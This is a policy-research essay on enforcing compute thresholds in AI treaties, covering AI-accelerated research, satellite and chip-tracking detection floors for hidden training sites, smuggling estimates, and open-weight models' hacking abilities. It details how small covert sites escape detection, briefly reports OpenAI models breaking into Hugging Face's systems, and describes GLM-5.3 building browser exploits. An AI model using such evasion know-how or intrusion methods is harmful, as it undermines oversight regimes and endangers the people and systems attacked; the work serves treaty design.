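*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, explains that this affects the two leading proposals differently. Under the MIRI agreement, every legal run would stay below 10²⁴ FLOP, so methods that need larger runs would be hard to find and of little use. The threshold would last longer than a g of 3 implies, and the case for also banning research would be weaker.

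Plan A would let the largest runs grow from 10²⁶ FLOP to 10³² by 2035 while trying to hold back algorithmic progress. Forethought doubts this would work, because bigger runs make it easier to notice methods that depend on scale. If nobody had invented the transformer, even a clumsy version would stand out in a run of today's size, because it would beat an LSTM by perhaps a hundredfold.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* points out that developers with few chips can copy methods from the leading companies, or train on the outputs of those companies' models, instead of inventing everything themselves. An agreement that stopped the leaders' research would gradually leave less to copy. A violator would have the methods that existed on the day of the agreement, plus whatever its own staff and the open literature could add.

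### AI systems that do research

Everything so far concerns progress by human researchers, but AI systems now do a growing share of the work and could raise g even if chips stayed scarce. The best evidence comes from Anthropic, where a team from METR spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), the team studied internal test results for released and unreleased models, records of training compute and staffing, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 people.

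METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. The team was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed 80 per cent of it to help from AI. Lorica reports that the speed-up ranged from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on how the team analysed the tests, and fell to 1.4-fold when they included other companies' models. Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, because it might help other developers move faster.

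A model's ability depends on both the compute used to train it and the efficiency of the methods. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculated that if compute grows no faster than before, efficiency has to grow two to three times as fast to double the overall pace of improvement. A g of 3 would then become a g between 9 and 27, so the fast case of 10 in the table above would be at the low end of what Anthropic may now be achieving. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study and did not see the redacted evidence.

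Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. If chips and labour matter equally, effective labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, or four- to ninefold. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra estimates that effective labour has to rise roughly tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally estimate that AI speeds them up about 12-fold. Kwa (2026) had earlier calculated from the growth in Anthropic's code that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output, though other METR staff dispute the calculation.

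People disagree about whether a shortage of chips would stop the acceleration. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in the next year. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, which Mowshowitz (2026) complains about in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Readers therefore can't see how much weight METR gave to the supply of chips.

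Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks METR gave AI too much of the credit. When AI makes researchers faster, they have more ideas to test, so a sensible company gives them more chips. After allowing for those chips, Tadepalli puts AI's own share of the speed-up below half. The calculation uses a model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

speed of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

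The equation roughly implies that a treaty cutting research compute to a tenth would slow progress to about 35 per cent of its former speed. Labour would have to rise about 6.6-fold to make up for that, which is less than the tenfold gain that Cotra thinks AI has already given Anthropic. So a cut that deep might only cancel what AI has added.

A real cut in computing power would probably have a larger effect than that, because AI workers need chips too. A developer with 257 H100s has to divide them between running AI workers and testing their ideas, so a cap reduces both the labour and experiment terms in the equation. The equation also assumes that labour can always substitute for experiments, which is doubtful when chips are very scarce.

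The value of g therefore depends heavily on which compute an agreement limits. If it capped only the size of each training run, companies could still run AI researchers and small experiments on whole data centres, and g might stay near 10 or go higher. If it also limited the compute used for research, as Tadepalli favours, g would probably fall below 3. For a hidden site of a few hundred chips working alone, a g between 1.5 and 2 seems reasonable, although the evidence for any such figure is thin. A violator who could steal methods from legal laboratories would do much better.

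### Who gains when training gets cheaper

The value of g is only part of the problem, because falling costs help everybody, including the leading developers. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, separate two effects. The access effect is that more people can afford to train a model of a given ability. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that the same budget buys a better model than before.

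In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz argue that a company with a very large budget will be the first to reach a dangerous ability, followed by smaller companies and eventually individuals. By then the big company will have better models, which it can use to defend against the weaker ones, for example by finding and repairing software flaws before attackers exploit them. Heim and Pilz call the time between the first discovery and the wider spread the critical period. Governments can use this period to prepare if the company warns them.

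If an agreement halts the leading developers, efficiency gains still let others reach existing capabilities with less computing power (the access effect), but they no longer let the leaders reach new ones (the performance effect). Everyone else then catches up. The agreement would create by law what Pilz and colleagues call a performance ceiling, which also occurs when a task leaves almost no room for improvement, such as when a program reads handwritten digits almost perfectly.

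The table compares a leader with 25,700 H100s and an outsider with 257, each doing one 90-day run. It assumes a g of 3 and gives the FLOP that today's methods would need to produce the same model.

| Years from now | Outsider | Leader, no agreement | Leader, halted today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 2 | 9 × 10²⁴ | 9 × 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 4 | 8 × 10²⁵ | 8 × 10²⁷ | 10²⁶ |
| 5 | 2 × 10²⁶ | 2 × 10²⁸ | 10²⁶ |

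Without an agreement, the leader stays a hundred times ahead indefinitely. If an agreement halts the leader, the outsider overtakes it after a little more than four years. If the halt also lowered g to 1.7, because the leaders' laboratories had been finding most of the improvements, the outsider would need between eight and nine years.

Most proposals would cap the compute in a training run rather than stop training. Leading developers would keep improving, since better methods would make each permitted run more productive. But their lead would shrink to the gap between the threshold and the largest run that a violator could hide. Under the MIRI agreement there might be no gap, because a hidden site with 257 H100s could reach the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days and so match the best new model that anyone could legally train.

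The halt could also leave governments without early warning of dangers. According to Heim and Pilz, the large companies discover dangers first and can warn governments. If those companies stop before they reach a dangerous ability, the first developer to reach it may be one that violates the halt and warns nobody.

A halt could still be right. If nobody can control a sufficiently capable system, the leading developer creates the danger by building one, and a better model would be no defence. Pilz and colleagues accept that governments might have to restrict development in that case. They also note that even if careful companies declined to use such a model, falling costs would still let someone else build one.

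### How low the requirement could go

These calculations all assume the compute requirement can fall forever, which can't be right, because no method could train a capable system with no compute. An estimate of the minimum would be very useful to treaty designers. If the requirement stopped falling at 10,000 chips, for example, satellites might always be able to find the training sites.

The human brain, the only known example of general intelligence, gives a rough idea of how much computing power such intelligence needs. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith reviewed several ways of estimating the brain's computing power in a 2020 report for the charitable funder Open Philanthropy. Estimates based on how neurons work mostly fell between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. Carlsmith thought 10¹⁵, about the peak speed of one H100, was more likely than not to be enough to match the brain, given the right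 software.

Twenty years is about 630 million seconds. At Carlsmith's middle estimate of the brain's computing speed, a brain would do 6 × 10²³ FLOP in that time, which 160 H100s could match in 90 days. His low estimate gives 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, which two H100s could match in the same 90 days, and his high estimate gives 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would require about 16,000 H100s.

Only the high estimate would help inspectors much. Starting from 10²⁶ FLOP, a g of 3 would bring the requirement down to the middle figure in under five years, and a 160-chip site is far too small to find from space. The brain isn't a true lower bound, because a dangerous system would not have to control a body and so might need less compute. But a developer might also need much more, because evolution gave the brain a great deal of structure before birth and the developer would have to find an equivalent.

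Dangerous AI systems built for a narrow task could need much less computing power. Pilz and colleagues put the compute for AlphaFold, the protein-structure program, at only 10²⁰ FLOP, which one H100 chip could perform in a little over two days. They warn that similar tools could help someone develop biological weapons.

Every measured value of g comes from deep learning, which trains large networks by many small adjustments, but quite different methods may also exist. A person learns to speak and reason from well under a billion words, while developers train leading models on trillions. So a method that learns from far less data is possible, but nobody knows how to build one or whether it would run well on AI chips. If someone found one, the requirement could drop far and suddenly, and the past trend would not predict the drop. Inspectors might also miss the research because it may need little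 hardware, as the transformer's inventors needed only one machine.

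## Check how small a facility inspectors can still find

A monitoring regime can cope with cheaper training runs until a dangerous run needs so few chips that inspectors can't find the site hosting it. In July 2026 Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, tried to work out where that limit lies and whether a regime's other tasks have similar limits. For each task they looked for an "enforcement breaking point", the threshold at which the measures stop working.

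Only the search for undeclared facilities has a lower size limit, at around 10,000 H100-equivalents. Designers have given this search less attention than other parts of a monitoring regime. Of eight proposals reviewed, those by Al Ramiah and colleagues and by Aguirre contain no measure for finding hidden sites.

### Supervising the chips inspectors know about

As a last resort, inspectors can cut the power to a building, which works whatever the size of a dangerous training run. If the number of chips needed for such a run falls from 25,000 to 250, the work at each declared site stays the same.

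Koopmanschap and Barten attach two conditions. The agreement must cover only AI chips, since older and general-purpose processors lack built-in security features. If an AI chip also lacks them, inspectors must be able to tell from outside what it is doing, for instance by measuring its power draw and network traffic. Nobody yet knows whether such measurements would work for every kind of chip.

Inspection still costs more as the threshold falls, because more sites exceed it. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts (MW), and 10,000 to 30,000 draw more than 0.1 MW. Not all of them hold AI chips, but inspectors could have many times as many buildings to visit if they had to supervise sites of 100 chips rather than 10,000.

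For now, switching off is also nearly the only dependable option. David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, concludes in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026) that the technical tools for checking a running data centre aren't ready. A treaty that paused training today would therefore probably shut data centres down and rely on inspectors and satellites, and better tools would let the data centres restart. Scott Alexander, who wrote small parts of the Plan A scenario, estimates in the Astral Codex Ten blog post *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that such tools are one to two years away. Scher and Thiergart expected most of them to need years of research. The wait affects how long an agreement can last, because governments would find it much harder to keep data centres shut than to monitor them.

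### Tracking new chips

New chips are easier to track because so few companies can make them. Besides TSMC's factories and ASML's machines, an AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory, which only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce, and advanced packaging, the step that joins the memory to the processor. No other company offers packaging at a scale and quality comparable to TSMC's.

In the regime that Koopmanschap and Barten describe, officials would track each chip to a declared data centre, refuse transfers outside the regime by default, and stop production at any factory they couldn't track. In the worst case, the parties could halt all production of new chips. A low threshold makes theft more attractive, because 250 chips are easier to steal in transit than 25,000, but tracking doesn't suddenly fail at any particular number.

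Controls on chip factories weaken as dangerous runs need less computing power. No one could secretly make leading AI chips today, because the process is too complex and the factory would be too large to hide. If a dangerous run needed only a few hundred modest chips, a smaller and cruder factory might be enough. But that factory would still be bigger than the data centre it supplied, so hidden data centres would become too small for inspectors to find before hidden factories did.

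Two other estimates of smuggling under American export controls fall within Epoch AI's range. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, somewhat below Epoch AI's median. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman 2026), a more recent analysis, estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. At about one kilowatt each, that would be about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, close to the top of Epoch AI's range.

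Chinese companies also rent chips in other countries. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled and remotely used chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. Tracking alone can't detect remote use, because a chip can be at its declared location while someone on another continent trains a model on it. Inspectors would have to supervise the data centre to notice this.

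Trade records can expose smuggling after the fact. Juniewicz compared the trade that China and Malaysia reported for 2024 and 2025 in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Two governments that agreed to compare records could check every shipment this way as it happened. American policymakers are also considering location verification, which covers methods for working out where a chip is.

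### What gives a data centre away

A computer turns almost all the electricity it uses into heat, and the equipment that removes the heat is usually outdoors. Epoch AI identifies AI data centres in satellite images by their cooling equipment, backup generators and electrical substations. Koopmanschap and Barten treat cooling as the most useful of these signs and examine it at three sizes of site, from largest to smallest.

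A site of 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 MW. Its owner would normally remove that much heat with cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW. The chips would fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 per cent of the rest. A row of tall towers beside such a small building therefore stands out.

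A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents draws about 1 MW and usually has an air-cooled chiller, a long box on the roof or on a pad beside the building. Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and medium-sized offices have the same kind of chiller. A site with 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-metre container, cooled by outdoor units like those of an air-conditioned shop. Equipment of that type serves 43 per cent of American commercial buildings, so seeing it does not help an analyst identify an AI site.

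Electricity records likewise become less useful as facilities get smaller. An AI data centre draws power steadily day and night, while most businesses use far less after closing time. At 10 MW, the other customers with a steady load include roughly a thousand data centres, cryptocurrency mines (officials have identified 137 in the United States alone), smelters, chip factories and paper mills. At 0.1 MW, there are millions of mid-size customers, and those with a steady load include many ordinary businesses with refrigerators or telephone equipment.

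Even a good test can become impractical as the number of innocent sites grows. Suppose a method wrongly flags one per cent of them. Among 2,000 innocent sites it would produce 20 false alarms, which a small team could visit. Among a million it would produce 10,000, and the team would probably give up before it reached the hidden facility.

Other methods have the same weakness or need help from the country under suspicion. Aircraft can capture more detail than satellites, but only of the outside of a building, and they need permission to fly over it. Inspectors can use power records only if power companies hand them over. Vibration and noise sensors must stand near the site, so inspectors can use them to confirm a suspicion but not to search a country. The distinctive network traffic of a training run stays inside the building. Satellites need nobody's permission, so they are the natural choice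 for a first search despite their limits.

### How firm the 10 MW figure is

The 10 MW floor is based largely on a program Joshua Clymer published in 2025, which sorts satellite images into data centres and other buildings. In Clymer's test, the program recognised every data centre above 10 MW but missed all four smaller ones in the sample, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW.

Four misses are very little evidence about small sites, because a program that found half of them would still miss four in a row about one time in sixteen. The sample contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the program may start to fail anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that a single open analysis shows only that detection is possible at 10 MW, and that inspectors who tried harder might find smaller sites.

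In a real search, the smallest facility inspectors can find could also be larger than 10 MW. Clymer could test the program only on sites that were already identified, whereas inspectors would have to search a whole country for unknown ones. Epoch AI's researchers map data centres from permits, company documents and satellite images. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, they warn that some sites will be too obscure to appear in any news story, rumour or database, and that the many data centres below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of compute. A 100 MW site holds around 100,000 H100-equivalents. Governments that scanned images of all their partners' territory wouldn't depend on rumours, but no public test shows how well that would work.

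All these figures assume that the owner isn't trying to hide the site. Concealment adds a great deal of uncertainty, and Koopmanschap and Barten say they haven't investigated it enough. They think a site of 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to conceal, but they can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000.

Satellites detect cooling equipment, which depends on megawatts, while a treaty counts chips. The conversion of 10 MW into 10,000 H100-equivalents assumes one kilowatt for each, but newer chips do more arithmetic per watt. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) puts the power demand of that total at over 10 gigawatts, or about 0.67 kilowatts each, so 10 MW of average hardware already supports about 15,000. If future chips did four times as much work per watt as Koopmanschap and Barten assume, a 10 MW site could hold 40,000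 H100-equivalents. Today's run of 10²⁶ FLOP, which takes 25,700 H100-equivalents, would then need only about 6.4 MW. Better chips can therefore hide a run from satellites even if algorithms don't improve.

### Counting chips instead of buildings

Analysts can also subtract the chips whose owners they know from the total that factories have made, to see how many are left. Koopmanschap and Barten do this with Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a database based on company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports. Of 20.2 million leading AI chips produced, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to a named company, assigned 1.12 million to Chinese owners as a group and left 3.36 million under "other".

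Most of the "other" chips probably belong to ordinary owners. Epoch AI lists national AI projects, businesses that buy their own hardware, scientific laboratories, and smaller cloud companies, of which there are dozens. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these chips too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. That is a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster, and a very loose one, since a million H100s could do about 39 runs of 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days.

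The ownership figures also don't show where chips are. Epoch AI's separate list of large data centres covers only about three million of the 20.2 million chips, or 15 per cent. Its researchers deliberately concentrated on big, visible sites, so a fuller search would find more. The ownership figures count a chip under the company that bought it, even if someone else rents it, and by default they leave out Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling. Smuggled chips presumably appear under their first buyers, mostly in the "other" group, although they are in China.

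The 20.2 million total probably counts H100-equivalents rather than physical chips, since it fits the growth from the 15 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI reported in January. It is also out of date. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* reports that the world's stock of AI computing power has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that the amount added each quarter has grown more slowly since 2024, at about 2.5-fold a year.

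These rates allow a rough update. If the stock was 20.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and had grown 3.3-fold in a year, about 14 million of them arrived during 2025. Additions 2.5 times as large in 2026 would bring another 35 million, for a total of about 55 million. If inspectors still couldn't account for about five per cent of the stock, that would now be nearly three million.

By the update's figures, almost two-thirds of the world's AI computing power was added in the past year, and no treaty system tracked any of it. If a monitoring regime began a year later, inspectors would have to trace many more chips from old sales records.

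### Plan A's estimate of hidden compute

The AI Futures Project estimated how many chips a capable government could divert before an agreement. In its scenario *AI 2040*, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029. The project's supplement on covert AI projects assumes that the US carries out its side of the plan competently and that China, equally competently, begins diverting chips a year before the deal. The project estimated, with 80 per cent confidence, that China could acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute without giving the US unambiguous evidence of a violation. The median estimate is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, or about 0.75 per cent of the roughly 200 million in the world at the start of 2029 in the scenario.

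Few AI chips could stay hidden, according to Astral Codex Ten, because most sit in giant data centres that are easy to find, and customer records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC would lead investigators to most of the rest. The post says the two governments could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips. The remaining 1.5 per cent is slightly above the top of the supplement's range.

Koopmanschap and Barten's remainder of about a million chips is similar in size to the Plan A figure but a much larger share of the chips that existed when they wrote, about five per cent. They count the chips that outsiders can't explain using public information, while Plan A assumes that both governments open their companies' books. If the governments didn't, five per cent would be the safer number to plan for. The Plan A estimate also depends on judgement about how well each side would perform. Larsen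 (2026), in *Plan A*, a follow-up post published the day after the scenario, wrote that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and that the team still had substantial uncertainty.

Even the median amount of hidden computing power, 1.5 million H100s, could do about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days on the assumptions used for the chip counts. That is nearly 60 times the upper bound on the compute used for most of Anthropic's 2026 models. Plan A can tolerate this because the legal projects keep growing. In the scenario's main story, a covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, while the rest of the world uses around 100 million for AI research, 200 times as many. Plan A estimates that the covert project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors.

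The decade depends on the hidden project having to do much of its research alone, but Plan A would also make all AI research public, so the hidden project could use any algorithm that legal developers published. To limit this, Plan A would raise capability mainly by adding chips, which don't leak in the same way, and would restrict new algorithms. If the restriction failed, the period would be shorter than a decade.

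Under an agreement that halted the leaders, as the MIRI agreement would, the same hidden stock would be far more dangerous because a violator would not have to catch up with anyone. With 1.5 million H100-equivalents, it could immediately do training runs thousands of times larger than the legal limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. A strict halt therefore needs a much more thorough search for existing chips than Plan A does.

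### When a training run drops below the floor

The detection floor can now be combined with the falling chip requirement. The table shows how long it takes for a run that needs 25,700 H100s in December 2026 to fit into a smaller site, with the approximate month in which it happens. Each figure is

years = ln(25,700 ÷ site size) ÷ ln(g)

| Site size (H100-equivalents) | g = 1.9 | g = 3 | g = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
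| 10,000 (cooling stands out) | 18 months (May 2028) | 10 months (October 2027) | 5 months (May 2027) |
| 1,000 (looks like a hotel or hospital) | 5.1 years (December 2031) | 3 years (November 2029) | 17 months (May 2028) |
| 100 (fits in a container) | 8.6 years (July 2035) | 5 years (December 2031) | 2.4 years (May 2029) |

At the historical efficiency rate, a run like those behind most of the strong Claude models of 2026 could fit below the satellite floor before the end of 2027. Such runs would stay visible for long only if g were unusually low. A regime that lasted until 2040, as Plan A would, could keep the requirement above 1,000 chips only if g averaged less than about 1.3, and above 100 chips only if g stayed below about 1.5. Astral Codex Ten predicts that agreements that don't depend on trust will fail once academic-grade hardware is enough to train a dangerous system, because anyone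 could then be hiding a few scattered supercomputers.

The dates assume that a dangerous system takes 10²⁶ FLOP today, which nobody has established. If it takes ten times as much, every date at a g of 3 falls 2.1 years later. The dates also assume a 90-day run at 50 per cent utilisation on a single site. A developer willing to wait a year would need only about 6,300 H100s and could already stay below the floor. 10 MW of average hardware supports 15,000 H100-equivalents, and using that figure instead of 10,000 brings the first date at a g of 3 forward from ten months to six.

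Some thresholds, such as 10²⁵ FLOP (2,570 chips) and 10²⁴ FLOP (257 chips), are already below the detection floor of 10,000 chips. Satellites would not help enforce the MIRI agreement's ban against a single site just large enough to break it, so enforcement would depend on sales records, chip tracking and people willing to talk. A ban at 10²⁷ FLOP starts well above the floor, at 257,000 chips, but at a g of 3, a 10,000-chip site could reach the same capability after about three years.

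### What intelligence services and informants could add

Intelligence services can probably find smaller sites than open researchers can, because they have better images, intercepted messages and informants. Koopmanschap and Barten agree that this could lower the floor, though nobody outside those services can say by how much. A floor ten times lower would delay the crossing by ln(10) ÷ ln(g) years, which is 3.6 years at a g of 1.9, 2.1 years at 3 and one year at 10. If inspectors could find sites of 1,000 chips, they would gain about two more years at the historical rate.

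Combining detection methods helps as long as they fail for different reasons. If satellites, power records and informants each had an independent 50% chance of exposing a site, the chance that at least one would expose it would be seven in eight. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* expresses confidence that combined methods would make even an operation spread over many places highly unlikely to stay secret. But small size weakens several methods at once. A site that looks like a hotel from above also uses about as much power as one, employs few people and buys little equipment.

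Whistleblowers matter most for sites too small for satellites to find. Five of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed include protections for them, and the MIRI agreement would also monitor where AI researchers work. A worker can expose a site of any size, but a site with fewer workers has fewer possible informants. No public evidence shows how often a worker would come forward in a country whose government ran the project.

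### Searching once

Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if officials track every new chip, they need to search for hidden sites only when the agreement begins. That search would have to find sites that are not yet dangerous, because old chips become more useful as algorithms improve. A hidden site with 1,000 H100s would need more than six years to do a run of 10²⁶ FLOP today. At a g of 3, it could train an equally capable model in about 90 days by the end of 2029. The opening search should therefore aim for the size that will matter near the end of the agreement. For a ten-year agreement at a g of 3, that means sites of one or two chips, which no inspector could find. Searching only once is therefore a real advantage for an agreement of a few years, but a much smaller one for a longer agreement.

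### Limits that may come before the technical ones

Koopmanschap and Barten warn that law, commercial interests and national sovereignty may stop inspectors before any technical limit does. For example, a government might refuse to let foreigners visit its military computing sites, even if the visits would work well. They don't analyse how the United States and China would each check that the other was enforcing the rules at home.

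A deal between those two countries would cover most of the hardware, but not all. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that 72 per cent of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 per cent to China. The remaining 18 per cent or so is in countries that would have to admit inspectors and share electricity and sales records, either voluntarily or under pressure. At today's estimated total, that is around ten million H100-equivalents, several times either estimate of what could stay hidden.

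## Account for trained models and ordinary computers

A compute threshold covers only the training of a model. Anyone who has a trained model can run it on far less hardware than monitors can detect, so even a regime that caught every undeclared training site could not control the use of models people had already downloaded.

### Rules on training and rules on use

Running a model after training does not add to the FLOP counted toward a threshold, no matter how many people use it or why. While a company keeps a model on its own computers, it can watch for misuse, block users and withdraw the model. It gives up these controls when it publishes the weights (the model's parameters). *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), adds that the loss is permanent, because people can copy the files, remove the safeguards and run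 the model on private machines.

Even the largest open-weight models need little hardware to run compared with what training requires. In early November, the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, currently the strongest open-weight model, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. The file takes up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 when compressed (问舟, 2026, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*). An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 18 of them could hold the compressed version. At a g of 3, better algorithms would take between six and seven years to reduce the 25,700 chips needed for a 10²⁶ FLOP run to 18. A developer that publishes its weights makes the same reduction in a day, but only for abilities the published model already has.

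Eighteen H100s is just above the 16 at which the MIRI agreement would begin monitoring. But that limit is based on computing speed, and running a large model depends heavily on memory. Nvidia's H200 chip is as fast as the H100 and has 141 gigabytes, so ten or a dozen would be enough. Measuring speed also understates how quickly the ability to run models is growing. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the world's capacity for running AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

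### How far open-weight models lag

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long before each major open-weight model's release a publicly available closed model had first matched its score on a combined index of tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because the lag grows until somebody publishes a better open-weight model. Earlier flagship releases were mostly two to six months behind at launch, including DeepSeek-R1 at 130 days.

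Other groups have used the same idea with their own tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, compared GLM-5.2 with earlier closed models in *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). AISI's tests and a newer comparison by Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, cover hacking ability.

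| Measured by | Open-weight model | Ability | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro (best overall) | General | 3 |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo (best American) | General | 6 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best available since January | General | 4 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | 6 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
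| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |

The real lag may be longer than most of these figures. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 tests and found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with secret ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the secret tests are probably the better guide. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. 问舟 reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked first among open-weight models and thirteenth overall in a comparison based on more than 17,500 real work sessions.

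Open-weight models' lag in hacking ability matters most for misuse, and it has changed quickly. AISI measured it at six to ten months through most of 2025. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps AISI had seen, and AISI warned that its narrower summer figure did not predict whether open-weight models would soon repeat them. Writing about an incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, Epoch AI said that open-weight models did not yet have hacking abilities at that level.

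Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August. It had trained the model on hacking tasks in controlled environments and held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the model was strong at building complete attacks by itself, an ability Anthropic had announced in Mythos Preview only five months earlier. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but CAISI also judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking.

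GLM-5.3 is closer to the frontier on some hacking tasks than on others. It scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known security flaws, and beat every closed model with a published score. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a flaw into a working attack, it scored 54.4 per cent, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100, according to jyn's *we have a year to fix security everywhere* (2026). The security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on thirteen simulated multi-stage attacks, and it completed three at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model.

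### What runs on one consumer machine

The latest systematic measurement of how soon frontier performance reaches a home computer is from August 2025. Epoch AI found that a single gaming card costing under $2,500, Nvidia's RTX 5090, could run models that matched the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier. In the text, a copy of which is on Longterm Wiki, Epoch AI cautions that the lag in real use may be somewhat longer because developers are more likely to tune small models to particular tests.

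The strongest open-weight models have since become too big for such a card. Kimi K3.1 Pro would need more than 40 of them just to hold its compressed file. Smaller versions still fit on expensive personal machines. Z.ai published one, GLM-5.3-Flash, at the end of August, and jyn, a programmer writing on a personal blog, estimates that the hardware to run it costs $5,000 to $15,000. One user got about 20 tokens (word fragments) a second from a machine costing around $6,000, which is faster than most people read. Nobody had published hacking scores for the Flash version when jyn wrote, so jyn guessed that it would do about as well as the full GLM-5.3 or slightly worse.

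A year is therefore still a reasonable planning estimate for ordinary abilities, if the machine can cost as much as a used car. People without such a machine can rent computing power. Epoch AI found that the price of running a model at a fixed level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. In AISI's tests, one simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, cost about $85 per attempt with either of two Claude models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro was the weakest of these models and got the least far into the network.

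### A browser attack for about $1,000

In autumn 2026, Ament, Edelman and Barry of Epoch AI tested whether an attacker with little skill or money could do serious damage with an open-weight model (*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, 2026). They gave GLM-5.3 an offline copy of the Firefox browser and the information that was public when each version came out, including security fixes that had not yet reached users. The model had up to 48 hours to build a web page that would read a file from the computer of anyone who visited it.

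It succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each success cost about $1,000 in compute, and the fastest took 12 hours. At two dollars an hour per chip, $1,000 is enough to rent ten H100s for about two days. A 10²⁶ FLOP training run takes about 110,000 times as many chip-hours.

The $1,000 excludes development costs. The researchers spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work, including building the test environment and running early experiments. A real attacker would have to pay some of that once, and could then repeat the attack cheaply. The researchers spent about another $100,000 attacking Google's Chrome and failed, though they think better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might succeed. They also told Mozilla, Firefox's maker, about a previously unknown flaw that the model had used, and Mozilla fixed it in its 27 October release.

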